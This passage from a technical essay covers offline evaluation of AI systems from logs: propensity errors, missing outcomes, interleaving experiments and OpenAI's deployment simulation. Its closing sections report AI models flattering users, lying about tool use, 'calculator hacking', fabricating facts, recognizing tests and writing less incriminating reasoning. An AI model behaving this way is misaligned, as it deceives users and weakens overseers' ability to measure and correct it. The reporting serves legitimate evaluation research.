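| Unmodified vLLM, 16-bit precision in both programs | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16-bit in both | 0.00066 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts), 16-bit in both | 0.00174 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16-bit in both, with an 8-bit key-value cache | 0.0061 | 6.1 | 450 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16-bit generation and 8-bit recalculation | 0.0083 | 8.3 | 4,000 |

The error varies between responses, so dividing every propensity by a typical factor would not correct it. If the gaps are small and independent from token to token, a total gap with a mean of 0.8 nats has a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats. For two thirds of responses, the true propensity would be between 0.6 and 8 times the recomputed one. Weighting 1,000 responses by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities would give an effective sample size of only about 200, even though both programs run the same model.

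A few tokens have much larger gaps than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps of nearly 1 nat on some tokens, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one greedy response, the first program wrote "The problem states that", but the second gave the highest probability to a colon and line break instead of "that". Recomputing propensities with the second program under greedy decoding would therefore give the logged response a probability of zero.

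Large gaps are especially common in mixture-of-experts models, where a rounding difference can send a token to different experts. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for training that must use the raw log-probability recorded when the program sampled the token. Storing each log-probability as a 32-bit number takes 4 kilobytes per 1,000 tokens. Engineers can instead eliminate the gap by making both programs add numbers in the same order, but this requires special software and can slow the model down.

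This matters little for a single short decision. If the choice is one token, such as the name of a tool, a gap of 0.0008 nats changes the propensity by less than 0.1%, although an occasional token has a large gap.

### Late and missing outcomes

Some outcomes arrive much later than others, which can bias a comparison. Suppose short and long answers both succeed 60% of the time. After an hour, the log contains 90% of the successes for short answers but only half of those for long ones, which take longer to read and use. An evaluator who stops counting at that point will find a success rate of 54% for short answers and 30% for long ones.

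The Decision Service avoids this by waiting equally long for every outcome and then filling in a default value, such as 0, if nothing has arrived. On MSN, it waited ten minutes. For a coding assistant, the wait may need to be weeks long, because a bug in its code can take that long to appear. If the log stores each event with its timestamp, later evaluators can choose a different wait.

A default of 0 is reasonable for clicks, because a reader who hasn't clicked on a headline after ten minutes probably won't. It is a poor default for ratings, because satisfied users often don't leave any. When a user leaves no rating, the log should mark it as missing and let the evaluator decide how to interpret it.

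Users who leave ratings may not be typical. Suppose systems A and B each serve 100,000 people and satisfy 60% of them. With A, 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, which produces 600 positive and 1,600 negative ratings. B flatters its users, so 3% of satisfied users leave a rating, while the rate among dissatisfied users is still 4%. This produces 1,800 positive and 1,600 negative ratings. As a result, 27% of A's ratings are positive, compared with 53% of B's, though both systems satisfy the same number of people.

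Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because users see an answer before they decide whether to rate it. Asking a random sample of users for ratings helps if the log records whom the system asked and who replied. If the reply rates differ between A and B, the ratings may still be misleading.

Companies can also leave gaps in their data by discarding records to save space. Criteo kept every clicked ad in its public log but only a random 10% of the unclicked ones. Lefortier and colleagues correct for this by counting each unclicked ad ten times. Without the correction, the click rate for banners with one product would appear to be about 5% instead of 0.5%. An AI company that keeps every conversation with a complaint but only some of the rest needs to make the same correction.

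### Outcomes that reward the wrong thing

Comcast wanted fewer customers to leave its chatbot before clicking or typing anything, but customers left for many reasons unrelated to the help offered. Rome and colleagues trained models with different candidate measures of success, and many of those models almost always offered nothing. Click rate alone also worked badly, because it gave the model no reason to stay silent when a customer didn't need help.

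The team eventually combined several events into one score. A click on an offer counted as 1, and an ignored offer counted against the model. If the chatbot offered nothing and the customer then started troubleshooting, the score was −1. The team also penalized the model if the customer left immediately. Developers can revise a score like this without collecting new data only if the log records each event separately.

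The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had a more serious problem with its measures of success. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This change and several others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

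OpenAI's A/B tests also use these ratings, so the test that favored the update partly measured what the training had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied on the favorable A/B test. It has since promised to block releases over such behavior even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI had earlier said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, in a statement quoted in the blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

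Recording which outcomes the model's developers used in training can make this kind of error easier to find. An outcome not used in training, such as whether the user returned to correct a mistake a week later, is a more independent test. The log should also include any memories about the user that the model received, because OpenAI found that these made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Precise version records would also matter for anyone studying that week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A record labeled only "GPT-4o" could therefore come from the old model, the new one or the new one with the changed prompt.

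### Checking the log

Faulty logs usually produce plausible results, so a company needs to look for errors deliberately. It can check the average weight, which should be close to 1 for any target policy that has overlap. In the log with the medication filter, using the delivered length and the original probabilities gives an average weight of 0.6 for a policy that always answers briefly and 1.1 for one that always answers at length. Lefortier and colleagues tested Criteo's log with a series of target policies, ranging from the logging policy to uniform random choice.

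An average over the whole log can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose every record gives short answers a propensity of 0.2, but the true figure is 0.1 on weekdays and 0.3 on weekends, with equal traffic on each. For a policy that always answers briefly, the average weight is 0.5 on weekdays, 1.5 on weekends and 1 overall. The company should therefore repeat the check by date, language, product and type of request. Very large weights also make the average unreliable. Lefortier and colleagues warn that ordinary confidence intervals probably don't hold for Criteo's banners with four or more products.

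Another check compares how often the system made each choice with the recorded propensities. If short answers have a recorded propensity of 0.2 in each of 10,000 interactions, there should be about 2,000 short answers, give or take 80. A count of 2,300 almost certainly indicates an error. The simplest versions of this check require the same options to be available every time, which was not true of Criteo's products. If a company records the available options and their probabilities for each interaction, it can add up each option's probabilities to get its expected count.

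The split between groups should also match the design at every stage. Suppose a company assigns 50,000 conversations to each of two systems and later finds outcomes for 48,000 of the first system's conversations and 45,000 of the second's. The assignment worked, but more of the second system's outcomes went missing afterwards. A table comparing the system assigned to each conversation with the system that answered would also show fallbacks and some routing errors.

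Engineers can also repeat the random draws. The Decision Service seeds each draw with the event's key and the application's name, and records which policy made the choice. Anyone can then rerun that policy on the same context and check that it produces the logged choice. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several failures by finding where a rerun first differed from the live system. In one case, this revealed that data had gone missing.

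The most complete test is to use the log to estimate how well another policy would perform, then compare the estimate with that policy's actual results from serving its own users. Rome and colleagues did this with click rates. When they calculated the effective sample size, they counted only records in which the chatbot offered something, because the others could not contain a click. Unlike the checks on weights and frequencies, this comparison can also reveal errors in how the company matches outcomes to responses.

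## Interleaving two systems for the same user

An A/B test compares different people, some of whom are hungrier, richer or surer of what they want than others. Interleaving removes these differences because each person gets results from both systems. Search engineers developed it to compare rankers, programs that order results. It is still in use. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes an interleaving test of every pair among five recommenders.

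### Three ways to merge two lists

*Balanced interleaving* tosses one coin to decide which list goes first. It then takes the next item from each list in turn and skips a turn if the merged list already contains that item. Suppose ranker A returns a, b, c, d and ranker B returns a, x, b, c. The merged list is a, b, x, c, d if A goes first, or a, x, b, c, d if B goes first.

One common rule credits a click to the ranker that placed the item higher, and to neither if both placed it at the same rank. Under this rule, B can earn credit only for x, while A can earn it for b, c and d. A user who clicks at random will give A three times as much credit as B.

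*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) found that this bias is common in practice. When a new ranker moves one product up, the products it overtakes each drop one place, which puts the new ranker at a disadvantage. The paper's correction, a form of inverse propensity weighting, divides each ranker's credit by its share of the positions that can earn credit. In the example, the shares are 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. If each item has a 10% chance of a click, A's credit becomes 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

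The correction can favor the worse system when users have no interest in the shifted items. Suppose A returns x, a, b, y, B returns c, y, a, b, and users click only on x and y. A's single credited click counts as 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 and B's as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so B scores higher even though A returned both clicked items and B returned only one. Bi and colleagues expect such cases to be too rare to matter.

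*Team-draft interleaving* fills the merged list two places at a time, with a new coin toss each time to decide which ranker goes first. That ranker adds its highest item that isn't yet in the list, and then the other ranker does the same. Each click counts for the ranker that added the item. Random clicks produce a tie on average, but the method can miss a real difference between the rankers or even favor the worse one.

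For example, suppose A returns *a*, *b*, *x* and B returns *b*, *x*, *a*. People always look at the first result, and they look at the second 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time. When they look at a result, they click on it 90% of the time if it is *x*, 10% of the time if it is *a*, and never if it is *b*. Shown alone, A would get 0.46 clicks per search and B would get 0.58. In the merged list, *x* always comes third, and each ranker contributes it half the time, so B gets no benefit from having ranked it higher. A gets 0.26 credits per search and B gets 0.18, so A wins the comparison even though B would get more clicks when shown alone.

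In *A Probabilistic Method for Inferring Preferences from Clicks*, Hofmann, Whiteson and de Rijke found that each of three earlier methods was either biased or insensitive to some differences. They proposed *probabilistic interleaving*, which picks a ranker at random for each place and then draws an item from that ranker's list, favoring items near the top. It divides the credit for a click according to how likely each ranker was to have contributed the item. Suppose the probability of drawing an item is proportional to 1 divided by the cube of its rank. If x comes first in the merged list, the chance that it came from B is about 77%, so a click on x counts as 0.77 for B and 0.23 for A.

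Interleaving can put a poor result at the top of the page. It also creates many possible merged lists, which makes it hard to store results in advance. This matters to Amazon because it serves almost a third of its search traffic from stored results.

| Method | Random choices | Main weakness | Possible merged lists of ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | One coin per search | Favors one ranker when the lists are shifted copies of each other | 2 |
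| Team-draft | One coin for every two places | Can miss an item's higher rank | Up to 32 |
| Probabilistic | A ranker and an item for each place | Can show poor results first, and credit is costly to compute | Over 3.6 million |

An interleaving method that produces a tie for random clicks still may not find the ranker that would get more clicks by itself. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves this for team-draft interleaving, probabilistic interleaving and a third method, optimized interleaving. In 1,000 simulated comparisons, interleaving methods settled on the wrong winner at least 2.2% of the time. They were unreliable when the two rankers' click rates differed by about 1% or less.

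### Airbnb's competitive pairs

Zhang and colleagues simplified team-draft interleaving for Airbnb, where the important outcome is a booking. The system tosses one coin per search. At each step, it takes the next unused listing from each ranker. If the two listings differ, they form a competitive pair and enter the merged list in the order set by the coin toss. If they are the same, the listing enters the merged list and neither ranker gets credit for it.

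In Airbnb's example, the current ranker C returns a, b, c, d, e and the new ranker T returns b, c, a, f, g. The coin flip puts C first.

| Step | Next from C | Next from T | Added to the list | Credit for a booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a, b | a for C, b for T |
| 2 | c | c | c | Neither |
| 3 | d | f | d, f | d for C, f for T |

The guest sees a, b, c, d, f. If T went first, the guest would see b, a, c, f, d. Each ranker is equally likely to get the higher place in a pair, so a guest who books at random favors neither.

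Airbnb's guests often search for several days before they book, so the system credits a booking to every appearance of the booked listing during the experiment. It then counts how many guests favored each ranker.

Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving tests with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same rankers. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates correlated at 0.6. Interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic. One deliberately bad ranker moved a random listing to the top of the page. The A/B test took weeks to become conclusive, while interleaving detected the harm from one day's data on a fraction of traffic.

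Most of a saving this large probably comes from direct competition between the listings. Suppose 2% of users book, and a new ranker would raise this to 2.04%. An A/B test needs about 3.9 million users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If interleaved bookings split in the same ratio, 2.04 to 2, the new ranker's listings would get 50.5% of them, and interleaving would need just as many users. For interleaving to need only a fiftieth as many, the new ranker's listings have to get about 53.5% of bookings. This is plausible because a ranker may influence which listing people book much more than whether they book at all.

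Interleaving can also mislead because it puts the two systems in direct competition. Airbnb tested a new ranker that moved some listings up to serve a second goal and was meant to keep bookings steady. The A/B test showed no change in bookings, but interleaving showed a large loss. Guests accepted the new ranker's listings when they saw only those, but preferred the old ranker's listings when the two appeared together.

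### Computing both rankings but showing one

Interleaving also works badly for rankers that optimize the whole list, for example by making it more diverse, because merging breaks up the list. Airbnb therefore developed an alternative called online counterfactual evaluation. The system computes both rankings for every search but shows each user results from only one ranker throughout the experiment. When the user books a listing, the system checks where the other ranker would have put it.

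If the ranker that the user saw placed the listing higher, it earns a gain of

$$g = 1-\gamma^{\max(|r_{\text{shown}}-r_{\text{other}}|-\alpha,\;0)}$$

where the two $r$ values are the listing's ranks, $\gamma$ describes how quickly attention falls down the page and $\alpha$ is the difference in rank that the company treats as unimportant. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 2$, a listing that was third on the page but would have been tenth earns $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 0.41. A difference of one or two places earns nothing. The company compares the average gain between the two groups of users.

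Across 30 tests, the main measure, which combines this gain with another estimate, correlated at 0.65 with A/B results. It needed about 1/15 of the traffic of an A/B test, and the gain alone needed about 1/100. The method was better at handling rankers with a second goal because users always saw a complete ranking.

Interleaving's failures mostly involved rankers that respond to a user's recent activity. Both rankers receive the same activity data, including clicks on results that only one of them supplied. A ranker that uses this data much better can therefore benefit from engagement with the other ranker's results.

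### Results at Amazon, Microsoft and DoorDash

The table compares Airbnb's results with those of three other companies.

| Company and method | Experiments | Reduction in traffic | Match with A/B tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, competitive pairs | 29 | About 50 times | Same direction in 82%, correlation 0.6 |
| Airbnb, one ranking shown | 30 | About 15 to 100 times | Correlation 0.65 |
| Amazon, corrected balanced | 10 | About 60 times | Same direction in all 10, correlation 0.89 |
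| Microsoft, team-draft | 38 | About 100 times | Same direction in 42–76%, or up to 87% with better credit rules |
| DoorDash | 5 | About 67 times, or 384 after removing uninformative records | Not reported |

Each of Amazon's ten tests covered between 2.6 million and 54 million sessions. Without the correction, balanced interleaving chose the wrong winner in three of them. In the most unbalanced of these, one ranker had only 36% of the positions that could earn credit. The corrected method chose the right winner in all ten tests, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

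Amazon later collected 75 pairs of interleaving and A/B tests. In *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the two methods disagreed about as often as random error would predict. Their formula slightly overstates how much disagreement random error would cause, because it counts cases in which both tests are wrong and therefore agree. If each test has a 20% chance of getting the direction wrong, the formula gives a 36% chance of disagreement, but the correct figure is 32%.

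They also used the 75 pairs to convert interleaving results into expected A/B results. For one new treatment, the predicted change in a metric was −0.32% (confidence interval −0.43% to −0.21%). The A/B test measured a change of −0.15% (−0.42% to +0.12%), using about 100 times as many samples as interleaving.

*Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, by Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, compared ordinary click counts from interleaving with eight A/B measures in tests Microsoft ran on a commercial search engine in 2014. Agreement depended heavily on the A/B measure, ranging from 42% for the time until a satisfied click on the top result to 76% for the number of searches with such a click. A satisfied click is one that a classifier judges likely to have met the user's need, based partly on how long the user stayed on the page.

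When the researchers counted only satisfied clicks in the interleaving tests, agreement with the full-size A/B tests on searches with a satisfied click rose from 71% to 87%. They estimated that a repeated full-size A/B test would agree with the first only 87% to 96% of the time, so perfect agreement is not a realistic goal. An A/B test with as little data as the interleaving tests would agree with the full-size one only about 60% of the time.

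DoorDash, a food delivery company, reports the largest savings. *How DoorDash is pushing experimentation boundaries with interleaving designs* (Knapik and Sajin, 2024) describes removing records in which the user took no action or the rankers made similar choices. This raised the average saving from 67 to 384 times. But the remaining records cover only part of the traffic. In one example, conversion fell by about 33% in these records, which amounted to a drop of less than 0.0027% across the service.

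Interleaving also makes it hard to compare speed, because the system can't merge two lists until both are ready. If a new ranker is slow, users wait for it whichever results they choose, so the delay doesn't count against the new ranker. DoorDash addresses this by comparing users who get merged lists with users who get ordinary ones. Knapik and Sajin also recommend running about a dozen interleaving tests alongside A/B tests before relying on interleaving alone.

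### Comparing two assistants

A company can use these methods for lists within an assistant, such as suggested questions or links to sources. It can't merge two written answers item by item, because alternating their sentences would make the text incoherent. It can instead show both answers, switch models between turns, or offer two short completions.

With *side-by-side answers*, the user chooses between two complete responses. The unit of credit is one pair of answers, and the system should randomize their positions. Suppose users would choose B's answer 55% of the time if position didn't matter, but the answer on the left gains ten percentage points. B then wins 65% of the time on the left and 45% on the right, so randomizing positions gives an average of 55%. If B always appeared on the right, it would win only 45% of the time and A would seem better.

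The conversation must continue from one of the answers, usually the one the user chose. Later pairs of answers are still fair comparisons because both models receive the same history. But nobody can credit the success of the whole conversation to either model, and if a conversation continues from model B's answer, B had already done well in it.

A second answer of 300 words takes users another 75 seconds to read at 240 words per minute. People in a hurry may skip the choice, which would make the remaining choices less representative of all users. Users also usually choose before they have tried either answer, so a confident mistake can beat a cautious correct answer. As at Airbnb, an answer that would have satisfied someone by itself may lose when a more attractive one appears beside it.

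*Switching models between turns* avoids the extra reading. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu et al., 2024) describes an early example on Chai, a platform for entertaining chatbots. For each turn, the system randomly picked one of three models, each with 6 or 13 billion parameters. The chosen model received all the earlier replies, including those from the other two.

The researchers wanted to build a better chatbot, so they did not credit individual turns to models. They gave each group of users either the blend, one of its three models or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and followed the groups for 30 days. The paper gives the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. They scored initial engagement relative to one of the three models, which was set at 0. The other two scored 0.1 and 0.2, GPT-3.5 scored 0.5 and the blend scored 1.7.

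If each model had affected users just as it did alone, the blend should have scored between 0 and 0.2. Its much higher score suggests strong carryover from one turn to the next, or a benefit from variety. If such a log included outcomes for each turn, it could be used to compare the models' effects on the user's next message, since each model has a propensity of 1/3. It couldn't be used to predict how users would react to one model throughout. The burden on users is also harder to see, because they may notice sudden changes in tone or ability without knowing the cause.

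*Paired code completions* are closer to Airbnb's method. An editor shows two suggestions for the same place in a file, and the programmer accepts one or neither. If the suggestions are identical, neither model should get credit. Comparing them takes little effort when each is a line or two, but the effort grows quickly with longer code.

Accepted code stays in the file and influences later suggestions from both models, so the company needs to record which model wrote it, particularly if it measures whether the code is still there the next day. Differences in speed also complicate the comparison, as they did at DoorDash. If A takes 0.2 seconds and B takes 0.5, waiting for both hides A's speed advantage, while showing each suggestion as soon as it is ready gives A a head start.

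Airbnb's alternative may suit assistants better than any of these. Both models generate a response, but the user sees only one, chosen at random. This is most useful for short outputs, such as tool calls, because the two models will often produce identical ones. Suppose their calls differ in 10% of requests, and B succeeds ten percentage points more often on those. Across all requests, the difference is only one point, so comparing just the requests where the calls differ reduces the traffic needed by a factor of about ten. Long answers will almost never be identical, so a company would pay for a second answer without reducing the traffic it needs.

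| Design | Unit of credit | Carryover | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side answers | A pair of answers | The chosen answer shapes later turns | Reading both and choosing |
| Switching between turns | A turn | Each model continues from the others' replies | Possible changes in tone or ability |
| Paired code completions | A pair of completions | Accepted code stays in the file | Small for short code, plus any delay |
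| Both generated, one shown | A user, conversation or turn | The same as in an A/B test with that unit | Possible delay |

### What a third model can use

An interleaved log records a comparison of two particular systems, A and B. An evaluator can compare a new pair of rankers by applying inverse propensity weighting to whole merged lists. *Estimating Interleaved Comparison Outcomes from Historical Click Data* (Hofmann, Whiteson and de Rijke) tested this in simulations with up to 500,000 logged searches for each query and pair of rankers.

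Comparisons based on team-draft logs picked the better of two new rankers only 7.4% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, presumably because most logs contained no lists that the new pair could have produced, so there was no winner. Probabilistic interleaving was right 65.4% of the time without reweighting and about five percentage points more often with it. A simpler version of the reweighting did much worse because a few records had weights as large as ten billion.

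The reweighted method requires known probabilities and overlap. Airbnb's method allows only two merged lists per search, so its logs rarely include the lists that a new pair of systems would produce.

Evaluators can reuse more of the data by weighting clicks on individual items instead of weighting whole lists. In Airbnb's example, listing f appears in fourth or fifth place with equal probability. If users look at those places 40% and 20% of the time, they notice f in 30% of searches. If a new ranker puts f first, where everyone notices it, each logged click on f counts as 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 clicks. The log still contains no evidence about a listing that the new ranker adds if that listing was never displayed.

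Oosterhuis and de Rijke show that this kind of weighting gives unbiased estimates of the difference in click rates if a click depends only on an item's position and relevance. This assumption may not always hold, because listings from Airbnb's ranker with a second goal did worse when better alternatives appeared beside them.

A company can also add a new system to an existing ranking by testing it live against one of the systems already ranked. If a new system C beats B, and B beat A in an earlier test, C probably beats A. The 2023 Amazon paper tested this by interleaving all 45 pairs among ten rankers and found no statistically significant contradictions.

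Comparisons between assistants may be less consistent because assistants handle more varied tasks. Suppose traffic divides equally among coding, writing and casual conversation. From best to worst, users rank three assistants A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for writing, and C, A, B for conversation. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

In side-by-side logs, no user saw either answer alone, so evaluators can't use these logs to estimate how often A or B would succeed in ordinary use. The logs can still help them design a router between A and B, or check whether a judge makes the same choices as users. If the company instead generated both answers and showed only one, the log also contains ordinary outcomes with known propensities, which evaluators can reweight as they would for any A/B test.

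In either case, the company should keep both complete outputs, the random assignment and its probability. For lists, it should also record which system supplied each item. For answers and completions, it should record where each one appeared, which one the user chose (or that they refused to choose), and which one later turns continued from.

Keeping only the winning answers would make the old models look better than they were. Suppose A and B each satisfy users 60% of the time, independently of each other, and users choose a satisfactory answer whenever there is one. Then 84% of the winning answers are satisfactory, so a new model that satisfies users 70% of the time would look worse than A and B even though it is better than both.

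## Regenerating responses from logged conversations

Unlike interleaving, regeneration can test a model that no user has seen. OpenAI's version, Deployment Simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

### From logged conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues first draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message drawn, they delete everything that follows it in the conversation. If a conversation has three user messages and the second is drawn, the sample contains the first message, the current model's reply to it and the second message.

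The new model then writes its own reply to the second message, in conditions as close to production as possible. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of categories and settle on a grading prompt for each category. The share of new replies that the grader flags is their forecast for that category. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

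Using the same grader for simulated and real replies makes the comparison fair. If the grader misses a third of the invented facts in simulated replies, it will probably miss about a third in real ones, so the forecast can still match the measured rate. But both figures would be too low, so a good match doesn't prove that the grader is accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 categories, eleven of which cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a tool call.

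The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumes that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model.

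The challenging prompts cover only nine categories, all disallowed content. Over the three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts could not indicate a direction because no model gave an unsafe answer to any of them. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. Across all tracked categories, simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

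Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Some of this is sampling error. At that real rate, a behavior appears only about 20 times in 200,000 replies, which by itself gives a 95% margin of error of about 44%.

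The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column compares simulation with the forecast of no change.

| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Simulated forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 | Simulation |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | Simulation |
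| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | No change |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | No change |

Overall, simulation did not beat the forecast of no change. The researchers had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If a behavior appears $K$ times in $N$ replies, a forecast of $p$ receives the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

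Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher average penalty. This rule penalizes a twofold error much more for a common behavior than for a rare one, so a few categories determined the result. Simulation's large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly offset its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and its error on calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

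This comparison is fragile enough that one copying error changed its result. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look worse and put simulation slightly ahead until they corrected the figure.

Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company can't use this result to choose between the forecasts before a release, because it won't yet know which rates will change. Selecting the categories that changed also puts the forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

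Simulation estimated the rate better than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. The average difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the prompts' estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that model's release, so OpenAI could have used the method to find it in advance. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 1.7 cases in 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

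To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Let $r(X)$ be the real rate for model $X$, and $r(X\to Y)$ the simulated rate when $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$. Then

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The ratio $r(X\to Y)/r(X\to X)$ measures the effect of starting from the old model's conversations instead of the new model's. The ratio $r(X\to X)/r(X)$ compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in simulation and in production, so apart from sampling error it measures how well the simulation reproduces the production environment. The two effects can partly cancel. If the old conversations raise a forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the simulated environment lowers it by a factor of three, the forecast is half the true rate.

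The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software than the one that served users. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation.

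A company can run the same check as soon as it has a log, before the next model exists. It has the current model regenerate a sample of its own logged replies, grades both versions and compares the rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, something that influenced the original replies, such as an input, tool result or setting, is missing from the log or different in the replay. The company should run the check while the model is still available, and again whenever the serving software changes.

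OpenAI now publishes this check in some of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from its production rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. To forecast the effect of a new model, OpenAI now simulates the old and new models on the same conversations and compares their rates. This method predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a flaw in the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. But the comparison can mislead if the flaw affects one model more, for example because only the new model uses a tool that the simulation reproduces badly.

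According to the same system card, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the release of GPT-5.5 that it could no longer fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the production rates. To avoid this, a company can keep a working copy of the old graders and sampling rules until it has run them on the new model's traffic.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model follows its developers' intentions. Logged conversations should reduce this problem because real users wrote the messages.

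Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from production or from an evaluation. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it. The traditional evaluations included coding problems, competition mathematics and tests of scheming.

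| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

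Results for newer models are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) described a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Several models had done the original work, and their combined rate was 0.76%. Astra and Sol were run on the same tasks, so the difference between them probably comes from the models themselves. The difference between Sol and the original work could come from the simulated tools, the change of model or both.

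Models still recognize purpose-written tests much more often than regenerated conversations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra stated awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehavior it observed weak evidence about Astra's alignment. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being evaluated.

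These measurements depend on the models writing down what they notice. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may be noticing fewer of them or just writing about them less. Asking a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts avoids this problem, but it measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, and the model may not do that unprompted.

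The graders also depend on the model's reasoning. For example, they identify a fabricated fact by seeing that the reasoning treats the information as untrue. If models stop revealing this, the rates measured in simulated and real conversations could both fall and still match, even though the behavior is just as common.

### Replaying agents that use tools

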